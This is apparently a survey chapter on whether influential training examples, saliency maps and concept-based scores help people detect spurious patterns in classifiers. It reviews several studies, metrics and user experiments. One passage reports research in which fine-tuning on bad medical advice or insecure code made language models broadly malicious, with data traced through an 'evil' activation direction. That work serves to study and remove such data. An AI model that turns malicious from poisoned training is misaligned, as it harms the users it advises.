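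A method based on coverage instead asks how well the chosen set S represents all the candidates. It adds up each candidate's similarity to its closest member of S:

F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈S sim(i, j).

Choosing one example from each group gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 from the first group and 1 + 0.9 from the second, a total of 4.7. Choosing one from the larger group and the outlier gives 4.2, so the first pair has higher coverage. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) combines this measure with influence. Its method repeatedly selects, from the 100 most influential documents, the one with the best balance of influence and extra coverage.

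They judge a set of examples by whether a weighted average of its gradients can reproduce the gradient of the test input. The score is the ratio, in decibels, of the test gradient's squared length to the squared error. Guessing a gradient of zero would score zero, and negative scores are worse. The ten documents ranked most influential by two gradient-based methods scored about −23 and −22, respectively. Sets of ten chosen for coverage scored roughly −20, those chosen by AIDE's selection rule scored between −21 and −20, and random sets scored −2.6.

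Random documents easily beat influential ones, probably because the influential documents had very long gradients. The weights in the average can't be negative and must add up to one, so they can't scale down a whole set of long gradients. The influential documents' score of −23 means that the squared error was about 200 times the squared length of the test gradient, as one would expect from outliers. The *least* influential documents scored −0.1, probably because their gradients, and so their average, were close to zero. The measure is therefore good at exposing oversized gradients, but a set with a high score needn't be informative.

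Ten documents chosen by word overlap scored +22, and adding coverage raised the score to +30. Briefly training the model on a set that scored above zero usually made the original output more likely. Schoenegger and Roth caution that relevance is necessary for a faithful explanation but doesn't guarantee one. They tested only small text-generating models, with up to about a billion parameters.

Selecting examples for diversity or coverage can also hide patterns. A reader recognises a pattern because it recurs in examples that otherwise differ, as when ten different lesions all have a patch. If a method measures similarity with the classifier's own representations, and the classifier relies on the patch, the method will treat all patched images as similar and may show only one of them. Measuring similarity with a separate model that ignores the patch would avoid this, but nobody can choose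 such a model with confidence before knowing the pattern.

### Minimal tests, and what a same-class rule would hide

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that any explanation by similar examples should pass:

- **Model randomisation:** the ranking of training examples should change if an untrained model replaces the trained one. Otherwise the explanation doesn't depend on the model.
- **Identical class:** the top example should have the label that the model predicted.
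- **Identical subclass:** the researchers merge the original classes at random into two large ones and train a model on those. If a test photograph shows a cat, the top example should also show a cat, and not a frog that happens to belong to the same merged class.

They applied the tests to images, texts and tables of numbers. The percentages below are averages over all the datasets and models:

| Score | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
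|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine of last-layer representations | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Relative influence | Passed | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Gradient product | Passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Gradient cosine did best overall, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. With a small network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, influence functions found an example of the right class 10% of the time, no better than chance. Relative influence found one only 12% of the time in the same test, so it did very poorly in some cases despite its better average.

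Gradient cosine does well on the identical-class test largely because, as in the two-class case described earlier, it pushes close neighbours with a different label down the ranking. For a simple linear classifier with any number of classes, it is the product of two cosines,

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′),

where x and x′ are the inputs, and r is the list of predicted probabilities minus a 1 for the example's own label. Suppose the model gives two examples the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and that their labels are the first and second class. Then r = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and r′ = (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), and their cosine is −0.79. Two examples with the same label can never have a negative cosine here.

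The two class tests measure whether an explanation will convince people, which is how Hanawa and colleagues present them. They argue that users who see a dog given as the reason for the label "cat" will lose trust in the model even if it is right. But a method that picked a random training image with the predicted label would score 100% on the identical-class test, so a high score on that test is little evidence of faithfulness.

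A same-class rule could still reveal some spurious patterns. If a patch makes the model call a lesion benign, the top benign examples may well have patches too. But the rule would hide malignant lesions with patches, which would help a reader separate the effect of the patch from that of the diagnosis.

Bacha and George's red square is a worse case. The training images that revealed it were of sheep, but the classifier predicted "cow". Restricting examples to the predicted class would have returned only images of cows, none of which contained the square.

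The identical-subclass test could be even less suitable for this purpose. Suppose the model put a photograph of a cat in the right merged class because of a watermark it had learned from pictures of frogs. A watermarked frog would then be the correct explanation, but the test would count it as a failure. A cat explained by a frog deserves a second look when the goal is to find patterns, because the two must share something the model uses to classify them.

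### Ranking data by their effect on a concept

All these remedies adjust how a method treats the training examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead changes which effect the examples are ranked by. It argues that asking which data affected one particular output tends to return examples that share that output's wording, even if the person asking cares about a broader behaviour.

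Their method needs a concept vector v, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to something people can name. Researchers can find one by training a simple linear classifier on the activations, or by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of separate features. If a(x′) is the list of activations for the test input, the strength of the concept is f = v · a(x′). Concept Influence puts the gradient of f where an ordinary influence function has the gradient of the test loss. With the sign set so that a positive score means the training example strengthened the concept, the score is

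−(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ g.

The main experiments used text-generating models rather than classifiers. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mixtures of harmless examples and harmful ones, such as bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. Such training can also make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. The researchers ranked the examples by their effect on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the models and had another language model rate how evil their answers were. Removing examples chosen by Concept Influence lowered the rating more than removing examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture.

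The results were less clear on a real collection of conversations with assistants. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%. A much simpler score, the product of v with the activations of each training example, did best overall. It uses no gradients and was about 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed completely when the harmful data were far from the subject of the test, as with the maths mistakes.

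Kowal and colleagues' way of summarising the rankings may be the more useful part of their work for detecting patterns. They use a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by feature and add up each group's influence, so a person can read a list of named features instead of guessing what ten examples have in common. One test answer encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The top features for this answer were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking with ordinary influence, and about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime with Concept Influence. The researchers report that the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times higher with Concept Influence, but this ratio means little because the two methods measure different quantities.

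Kowal and colleagues count the legal and tax features as irrelevant because they were looking for the source of the malice. Someone with no particular pattern in mind might find those features more interesting. A user who asked which photographs led a model to learn the concept "horse's body" could get a sensible list and never see the copyright tag. Concept Influence, like Han and colleagues' curve for word overlap, can only be used to examine a pattern that someone has already thought to represent.

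It doesn't remove the outlier problem either, because the formula still contains the training gradient g. A mislabelled example with a very large gradient can top the list for a concept just as it can for a single prediction.

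## Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds: can people find a pattern they were not told about?

In most cases so far, the people reading the examples already knew roughly what to look for. Even the nine students who searched film reviews knew that the planted pattern involved particular words.

Developers who check a new model usually have no such hint. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations help in that situation. In its example, an engineer receives a finished model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She has not been told that the model relies on a tag that a hospital adds to its images.

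### Planting a pattern and confirming that the model uses it

Adebayo and colleagues studied models that sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, and tell apart ten dog breeds in photographs. They planted one of three signals in the training images: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Each signal was paired with a single class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays.

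A model trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so the researchers measured how much it mattered. They took images without the signal c that the model had not already assigned to the linked class j, and added the signal. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigns to j:

SC(c, j) = P[f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j].

Here f(x) is the predicted class and x + c is the image with the signal added. Suppose a model labels 200 of 1,000 untagged hand images "pre-puberty". If adding the tag moves 720 of the other 800 into that class, the score is 720/800 = 0.9.

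The researchers called a model spurious if its score for any signal was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three signals and every class were below 0.1. A high score is direct evidence that the model relies on the signal, because the signal is the only thing that changes. The film-review model described earlier changed 34% of its predictions when researchers reversed the ratings, and a model with that much reliance would probably fall in the wide gap between the two cut-offs. A weaker dependence is presumably harder to see, so there is no reason to assume that explanations work better for such models.

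### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The experiment then compared explanations from spurious and normal models using three measures, which cover the situations a developer might face. The known-signal measure applies when someone already suspects the tag and can look at a tagged image. The cause-for-concern measure applies when nobody suspects the tag and the available images don't contain it. The false-alarm measure tests whether an explanation would make people suspect a model that ignores the tag.

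For saliency maps, each measure is a score for visual similarity. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges for four saliency methods on the hand X-rays:

| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
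| Cause for concern | Both models' maps of an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Both models' maps of an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but marked the blur poorly. They also produced false alarms. When the researchers gave a normal model a tagged image, the map often highlighted the tag even though the model's predictions didn't depend on it. Guided backpropagation, the method that marked the tag best, was also the worst for false alarms.

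The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by the researchers' guide, so the two models' maps of untagged images differed. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps fail to reveal an unknown signal. This is plausible because the engineer in their example has only one model and couldn't compare the two. But the scores alone don't establish it, and two normal models trained from different starting points might also produce rather different maps.

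The study also tested TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user, such as a hospital tag. Like Concept Influence, it represents each concept as a direction in the network's activations. It then measures how strongly moving in that direction raises the score for a class.

When the researchers included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, TCAV showed that the spurious models relied on them, but it struggled with the blur even when that was included. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. A variant of TCAV finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

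### When influential examples show the tag

When the test image contained the signal, a larger share of the most influential training images also contained it for a spurious model than for a normal one. This was true of all three signals, including the blur. When the test image lacked the signal, the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' rankings. They conclude that someone has to choose a tagged image and then notice that the top training images have tags too, which is unlikely unless the person already suspects the tag.

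A common quality check would have led a developer to trust the spurious models more. Adebayo and colleagues measured what share of the top training images had the same class as the test image, a version of the identical-class test described earlier. The spurious models scored higher, as one would expect if the tag determined the ranking, since all the tagged training images belonged to one class.

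The test image doesn't always have to contain the signal, though. Bacha and George's unmarked test sheep still led to training photographs with red squares. Similarly, an untagged hand that a model wrongly places outside "pre-puberty" could lead to tagged training images. The comparison by class wasn't designed to detect this, because it recorded each retrieved image's label, not whether it had a tag.

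These rankings also come only indirectly from the networks they are supposed to explain. Influence functions can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and computed influence for that model. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs. Two other ways of ranking training examples gave similar orders, with average rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76, so the result probably didn't depend on the choice of influence functions.

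### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess models that classify dog breeds. Of these, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 knew the field well, and 99 knew little or nothing about it. The team warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw saliency maps made with SmoothGrad, TCAV scores, influential training examples or, for comparison, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

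The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: spurious model | Warned: normal model | Warned: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With influential examples, the median rating was 3 in every case. Among people who had no warning, those who saw only predictions gave a median of 4, so the examples did lower ratings, but they lowered the normal model's rating just as much. The examples seem to have made people more doubtful in general without helping them tell a good model from a bad one.

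Only participants who were warned and had TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. This makes sense because a person who knows that a tag might be a problem can look up the TCAV score for "tag", while a person with ten photographs of dogs still has to work out what made them influential.

With saliency maps and TCAV, the unwarned group's median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one. Adebayo and colleagues don't count this as success, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. That standard is fair for deciding whether to release a medical model, but rather strict for a search tool, because a developer who felt slightly uneasy about a model might go on to investigate it.

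The rating is also an indirect measure of what people noticed. In pilot studies for a different experiment, described below, participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed the tag but not minded it. Counting how many named the signal in their written reasons would measure this more directly than the median rating.

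### A reply: information that people can't see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* responds to this work. In its subtitle, the researchers claim that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. They replace the human judge with the classifier mentioned earlier, which learns to tell spurious models from normal ones by their explanations. For each kind of planted artifact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 spurious and 70 normal models and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

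Suppose that 90% of the lists of influential examples from spurious models include a picture with a stripe, and 10% of the lists from normal models do. The best possible judge would call a model spurious whenever its list included a stripe, and would be right 90% of the time. Before seeing the list, the judge has 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of model it is. Afterwards, about 0.47 bits remain, so the list has provided about 0.53 bits of information. In information theory, this reduction in uncertainty is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

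The trained classifiers were not good enough to estimate the divergence reliably, so the paper reports their accuracy instead. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Planted artifact | Influential examples, flat shapes | Saliency maps, flat shapes | Influential examples, 3D shapes | Saliency maps, 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 88.7% | 79.9% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 88.1% | 83.1% | 86.7% | 99.6% |
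| Noise over the whole image | 79.5% | 71.7% | 70.3% | 98.7% |

Influential examples, which the researchers found with a version of TracIn, were quite informative about every artifact. They worked especially well for test images that belonged to the linked class but lacked the artifact, with accuracies between 82% and 94%. The unmarked sheep was such an image, so the success with it may not have been due to chance.

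More surprisingly, influential examples were still informative for test images from unrelated classes with no artifact, where accuracy ranged from 62% to 86%. A simulated ideal version of influential examples, which behaved exactly as theory predicts, did no better than guessing on these images. Real influential examples must therefore differ between the two kinds of model in ways that the theory doesn't predict and that a person would probably not think to look for.

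The paper also criticises Adebayo and colleagues' measures. In a simulation with saliency maps, the known-signal score was 1.000 for an ideal explanation and 0.965 for pure noise. The cause-for-concern scores were 0.991 and 0.996 respectively. Someone who saw only these scores could easily think the two explanations were about equally good. This is a serious problem for the saliency scores, but it doesn't affect the ratings people gave.

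The two papers are compatible because EDS measures whether an explanation contains information about the model, while the study with 200 people measures whether a person can find that information. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, labelled with the correct answers, whereas each person had to judge a model without any such training. A classifier would easily learn a faint but regular difference, such as a slightly unusual mix of shapes among the top examples, from thousands of labelled cases, but a person looking at a single case would find it nearly impossible to spot.

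The word "unknown" also has a weaker meaning in the reply than in the original experiment. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each artifact, so the one that detected reliance on stripes had learned from models that relied on stripes. In that respect it was better prepared than even the warned participants. A stricter test would be to train a classifier on models that rely on squares and test it on models that rely on stripes.

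Part of its success might come from the training data rather than the models. The spurious models were trained on a dataset with the artifact, and the normal ones on a clean dataset. A retrieved picture with a stripe could therefore show which dataset a model was trained on, even if the model did not rely on the stripe. The result for unrelated classes is harder to explain this way.

### Expecting every image to fit

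People can miss a pattern even when they are looking at the right examples. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, studied this with pictures of two made-up animals built from blocks. The animals differed mainly in whether one pair of legs pointed inwards or outwards. When the legs were in between, the model could also use colour, because one animal was more often red and the other more often blue. Changing the colour reversed about 7% of the model's predictions, compared with 42% for changing the position of the legs.

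Of the 240 people who took part, the researchers kept the answers of 192 and excluded the rest for careless answers or serious misunderstandings. Each person used one type of explanation. A grid showed 50 example pictures in five columns, sorted by how certain the model was of each animal. A second type showed artificial pictures that changed gradually until the model's prediction changed, a form of counterfactual explanation. The third showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions, which an algorithm had picked out as concepts. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The percentages of correct answers were:

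| Explanation | Legs | Colour | Background (irrelevant) | All five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of examples | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 80.8% |
| Gradually changing pictures | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Concepts | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Overall, the plain grid did about as well as the changing pictures and far better than the concepts. This is encouraging for example-based explanation, because a grid needs only the model's outputs. But the grid did poorly on colour, the one subtle pattern that helped the model. Of 71 participants, 59% got colour right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, since the only choices were "relevant" and "irrelevant". In a preliminary study with the same grid, 49% got it right. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier pilot with 30 people, found 43%. Participants also had more help than a developer would, because the questions named each attribute.

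Their written answers suggest that colour was difficult because many people would accept a pattern only if every picture supported it. One participant ruled out colour because both animals were sometimes blue, and most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others noticed that one animal was *more likely* to be blue and did better. Spurious patterns in real data usually have exceptions, so people who expect none will reject patterns that the model does use. Counting how often an attribute occurs in each group of examples would help, but someone has to think of the attribute first.

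The changing pictures made colour much easier to find, but they also misled some participants. The program that produced the pictures altered the background very slightly, and 12 of the 21 participants who reported seeing this decided that the background was relevant.

### Checking a label is a different task

Some studies that seem to favour examples asked people a different question. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public whether a model had labelled a photograph correctly. Some saw only the label and the model's confidence. Others also saw a saliency map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

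| Shown to participants | Correct judgements, everyday objects and animals | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM saliency map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Nearest neighbours helped with familiar subjects, where people could see that the photograph didn't match the other members of the class. They did harm with dog breeds, where many of the photographs were adversarial, meaning researchers had altered them slightly to make the model fail. The neighbours then often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people accepted the wrong label. When results on unaltered dog photographs were weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur in practice, people shown neighbours did best, at 82.9%.

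In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning experts, those who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time. With five or six people in each group, this is only weak evidence that experts get more from examples.

People can judge whether a label is correct without finding a spurious pattern. The ImageNet model described earlier recognised cartons partly by a watermark. If it labelled a real carton correctly, a participant in this study would score a point for saying the label was right, even without noticing the watermark. The study also took all the neighbours from the predicted class, which hides exceptions to a pattern.

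Knowledge of the subject makes a large difference to this task. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers a model's readings of handwritten digits, each with three similar training examples. Some digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and others came from Kannada, a language of southern India. Participants spotted 77% of the model's mistakes on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. Yet they rated the examples as slightly more helpful for the Kannada mistakes (3.71 out of 5) than for the familiar ones (3.49). The study shows that people's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it worked. It can't show whether the examples helped or hurt, because every participant saw them.

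A person who doesn't know how much Kannada digits can vary can't tell an odd example from an ordinary one. The same would apply to hand X-rays. A radiologist knows which differences between hands matter for estimating age, and so is better placed to recognise a difference that shouldn't matter.

Choosing the examples differently can help a little. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, a follow-up with 98 people, Ford and Keane (2025) tested neighbours typical of the predicted class. They found the image regions that mattered most for each class and made a prototype of the class from the median value of every pixel. They then chose the three training images that best matched the prototype in those regions. People who saw these images judged 70% of the Kannada predictions correctly and took about 13 seconds on each, compared with 65% and 16 seconds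 for people who saw ordinary neighbours.

Typical examples make a mistake easier to see because the test image looks out of place among them. But they can miss a spurious pattern, because they were further from the test image than ordinary neighbours were and so are less likely to share whatever unusual feature led the model to its answer. They would show the carton watermark, which was typical of its class, but probably not the cats in cartons.

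### Explanations that increase trust in a bad model

Several recent studies suggest that an explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes tests of saliency maps with 1,150 online participants, who studied a classifier's decisions on a few images and then predicted its decisions on new ones. One task was to detect a bias in a model that separates huskies from wolves. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than no explanation did.

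*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) gave people different amounts of information about an unfair model that assesses candidates. Those who received everything rated their trust in the model at 25.3 on average, compared with 16.8 for those who received the least. In the two groups with the most explanatory information, more people called the model fair and fewer recognized that it was unfair. Only three participants in the study showed even a partial understanding of which information mattered most to its predictions. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) also reports that comprehension and trust were inversely related for visual explanations of biased models.

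These studies didn't test influential training examples, so they don't show whether such examples have the same effect. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, influential examples made people less willing to use a model. In Ford and Keane's study, typical neighbours improved people's judgements without changing their trust. Examples may therefore be less likely to falsely reassure people than a long display of facts and charts, but no study has compared the two directly.

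Some tests of new explanation methods don't measure whether people can find a spurious pattern. *EPIC* (2025) explains image classifiers with prototypes. Its user studies tested whether people agreed with the model when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong, and whether they could tell which prototypes went with the correct class. A person could do well on both tasks without knowing that the model had learned a spurious pattern.

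### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, makes four arguments that designers should generally avoid case-based explanation, which means explaining a decision with similar training examples. Dodge notes that little evidence supports the approach, since a survey of 1,102 papers on it found fewer than five with adequate user tests.

People dislike explanations that use similar training examples. In two studies, participants compared four ways of explaining decisions about people, such as predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. They rated explanations that used similar cases as the least fair. In a third study, examples led people to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong, and didn't improve their decisions.

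Dodge also objects to the use of distance. Two inputs can be equally far from their neighbours, yet a move of that size would take only one of them across the boundary between classes. If the data leave out something important, such as a driver's alcohol use in an insurance model, cases that look close may differ in ways that matter. Dodge argues that an explanation based on neighbours misrepresents how the classifier reached its decision, unless the classifier itself works by comparing neighbours.

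The third argument is that a few examples are weak support for a strong claim. In 16% of test cases in one of Dodge's earlier studies, most people with identical records had the opposite outcome to the one the model predicted, so the explanation contradicted the decision. Finally, designers need access to the training data and permission to show it, which they may not have if it includes private records.

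These are good reasons not to use similar cases to justify a decision to the person it affects. They matter less to a developer looking for patterns, who doesn't need the examples to persuade anyone or prove anything. A neighbour that contradicts the prediction can even be a useful exception. The objection about distance still applies to nearest neighbours, but less to influence scores. Privacy is a practical obstacle for hospitals too, since the outside engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' example might not be allowed to see other patients' X-rays.

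One alternative Dodge mentions is the sensitivity explanation, which describes how a prediction would have changed if one feature had been different. This gives better evidence that the classifier relies on a feature than any list of examples does. But somebody has to choose which feature to vary, and the engineer would have no reason to try removing the hospital tag unless something had already drawn her attention to it.

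## Negation words and toxic comments: checking that the model depends on a candidate pattern

In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to read training texts and propose patterns that a classifier might have learned. They then check each proposal against both the labels and the classifier's predictions.

In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples and proposes patterns, without ranking the examples by influence. The language model has no access to the classifier, so its proposals describe only the training data. The later checks would work equally well on a pattern that a person noticed in a list of influential examples.

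Such guesses need checking. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of language models' behaviour by editing the models' prompts. Its set of false claims consists of hypotheses that an investigator thought promising enough to test, but for which the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by 15 percentage points or less.

### Patterns written as rules

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the full method to MNLI's sentence pairs and to CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They took 5,000 examples, balanced across the labels, from each training set. They gave these to GPT-4o without the labels, in batches of 40, and it proposed up to five patterns per batch. Withholding the labels prevented it from picking patterns just because they happened to fit the labels in a batch.

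Each proposal came with a rule, a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One MNLI rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "no", "not" and "didn't". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the researchers merged near-duplicates, 172 of the 625 MNLI proposals remained.

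The rules still don't always match their names. One that the paper describes as "contradictory absolutes" in the premise and hypothesis is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". Test results apply to the code, so it helps to read the code before interpreting them. The method also can't find patterns of topic or style, which are hard to write as rules.

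### Ruling out chance links with the labels

The researchers used 70% of the sample to look for links between rules and labels, and kept the other 30% to check them. For the negation rule, the published percentages correspond to roughly these counts in the held-out part:

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

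The odds that a contradiction contains a negation word are 158/342, and the odds for other pairs are 139/861. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.86. (The paper's introduction attributes this figure to the word "never", but its tables give it for the whole list.)

Fisher's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if negation and the label were unrelated, keeping the row and column totals fixed. In that case, we would expect about 99 of the 297 pairs with a negation word to be contradictions, so the observed 158 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

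However, 172 rules and three labels make 516 tests. If the researchers had accepted every result with a probability below 5%, about 26 would have passed even if none of the rules had any link to a label. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control this. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

pₖ ≤ (k/516) × 0.05,

where k is its position in the list. It accepts that result and all those before it. The smallest probability therefore has to be below about 0.0001 to pass on its own, and the tenth below about 0.001. On average, this keeps the share of false links among the accepted ones to about 5%.

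The accepted links then had to appear again in the held-out part, because the strongest links in any search are strong partly by chance. The odds ratio had to be at least 1.5 in both parts. The researchers also dropped rules that were true for more than 90% of the examples with the linked label, since these might just restate the task. From the rest, they chose ten rules that had high odds ratios, covered many examples and predicted the label accurately.

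These filters can still accept a link supported by very little data. The top-ranked MNLI rule is true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". Its odds ratio is 10.01, the highest of the ten rules, but judging by the percentages, it was true for only about six held-out pairs, five of them contradictions.

### Examples where the label disagrees

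The next filter is the first to use the classifier, which it tests on training examples that contain the pattern but don't have the label linked to it, such as a neutral pair with "never" in the hypothesis. A model that treats negation as evidence of contradiction should classify too many of these pairs as contradictions. The researchers kept a rule only if the model predicted the linked label significantly more often for these examples than for examples without the pattern.

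All ten MNLI rules passed the filter for both BERT and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining. The filter would save work if some rules failed, but it can't show that the model relies on a rule. For example, neutral pairs with negation might be harder than other pairs for reasons unrelated to the negation words.

### Editing the pattern out

For stronger evidence, Ravuru and Srivastava used counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrote texts that contained a pattern to remove it without changing the correct label. The code checked that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the edited text, without being told the expected label, to check that the label hadn't changed. If an edit failed either check, GPT-4o tried again with feedback.

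For each accepted edit, the researchers measured the change in the probability that the classifier gave to the linked label y:

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

(The paper's printed formula has the edited text in both places, apparently by mistake.) If BERT's probability for "contradiction" falls from 90% to 80% after an edit removes "never", Δp is −10 percentage points. Comparing each text with its own edited version cancels most differences in subject and difficulty. A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error to test whether the change is larger than the variation between texts would explain. The researchers considered a pattern confirmed if the model's probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the test's p-value was below 1%.

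They confirmed nine of the ten MNLI patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each model. Five of the ten were:

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Average change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
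| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava interpret the last row as a strong link in the data that the models don't use, but the results don't really support this. The average change was nearly as large as for the negation rule, though it came from 27 edited texts, compared with 421 for negation. The researchers calculated that a test this small would detect a real effect of the measured size only 34% of the time, so this result doesn't show whether the models use the pattern.

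### Why a small change in probability can hide reliance

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) works out how large a change to expect in a simple case, where the pattern is unrelated to the rest of the relevant content among texts with the same label. If a model has learned the training distribution exactly, changing the pattern then shifts its log-odds by the same amount for every text. For a pattern that is either present or absent, that amount is the logarithm of the odds ratio.

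By this reasoning, removing a negation word should divide the model's odds of "contradiction" by 2.86. A model that started at 50% would drop to 26%, one that started at 95% would drop to 87%, and one that started at 99.9% would drop only to 99.7%. The dependence on the pattern is the same in all three cases, but Δp is −24, −8 and −0.2 points. The assumption is too simple for negation, which affects what a sentence means. Still, the example shows that a 3-point threshold could easily miss reliance in a very confident model. Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid this problem.

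Ravuru and Srivastava tested five patterns on one collection of film reviews and eight on another, and confirmed none of them. The average changes were only about 0.3 and 0.7 points, even though typical odds ratios were around 5. The researchers expected this result because nearly all the patterns involved words of praise or criticism, such as "excellent" or "terrible", which are what the task measures. They describe the result as a sign that the test works.

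But a model that judges sentiment presumably uses words like "terrible". The edited review had to remain negative, so it must have contained other negative wording, which the model could use instead. If the model was also almost certain of its answer, removing some of the evidence might barely change its probability. So the test shows that the model didn't need those particular words, but not that it ignored them.

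The ten patterns selected from the IMDB reviews also didn't include numerical ratings, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found that another BERT model relied on them. Either GPT-4o didn't propose ratings or they ranked too low to be chosen. A known pattern can therefore go untested even when a language model processes thousands of examples.

### Insults, identity words and removing several patterns at once

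On CivilComments, the researchers confirmed all ten patterns for both models, and the effects were much larger. Removing terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points on average. Removing religious keywords lowered it by 43.0 points, removing frequent uses of "you" by 39.7, and removing interjections by 24.3.

Six of the ten rules contained words for groups that the dataset's makers had chosen to track, such as Muslims, Christians, and black and white people. GPT-4o had proposed these rules without seeing any identity labels. Together they covered six of the eight tracked groups, all except "male" and "female".

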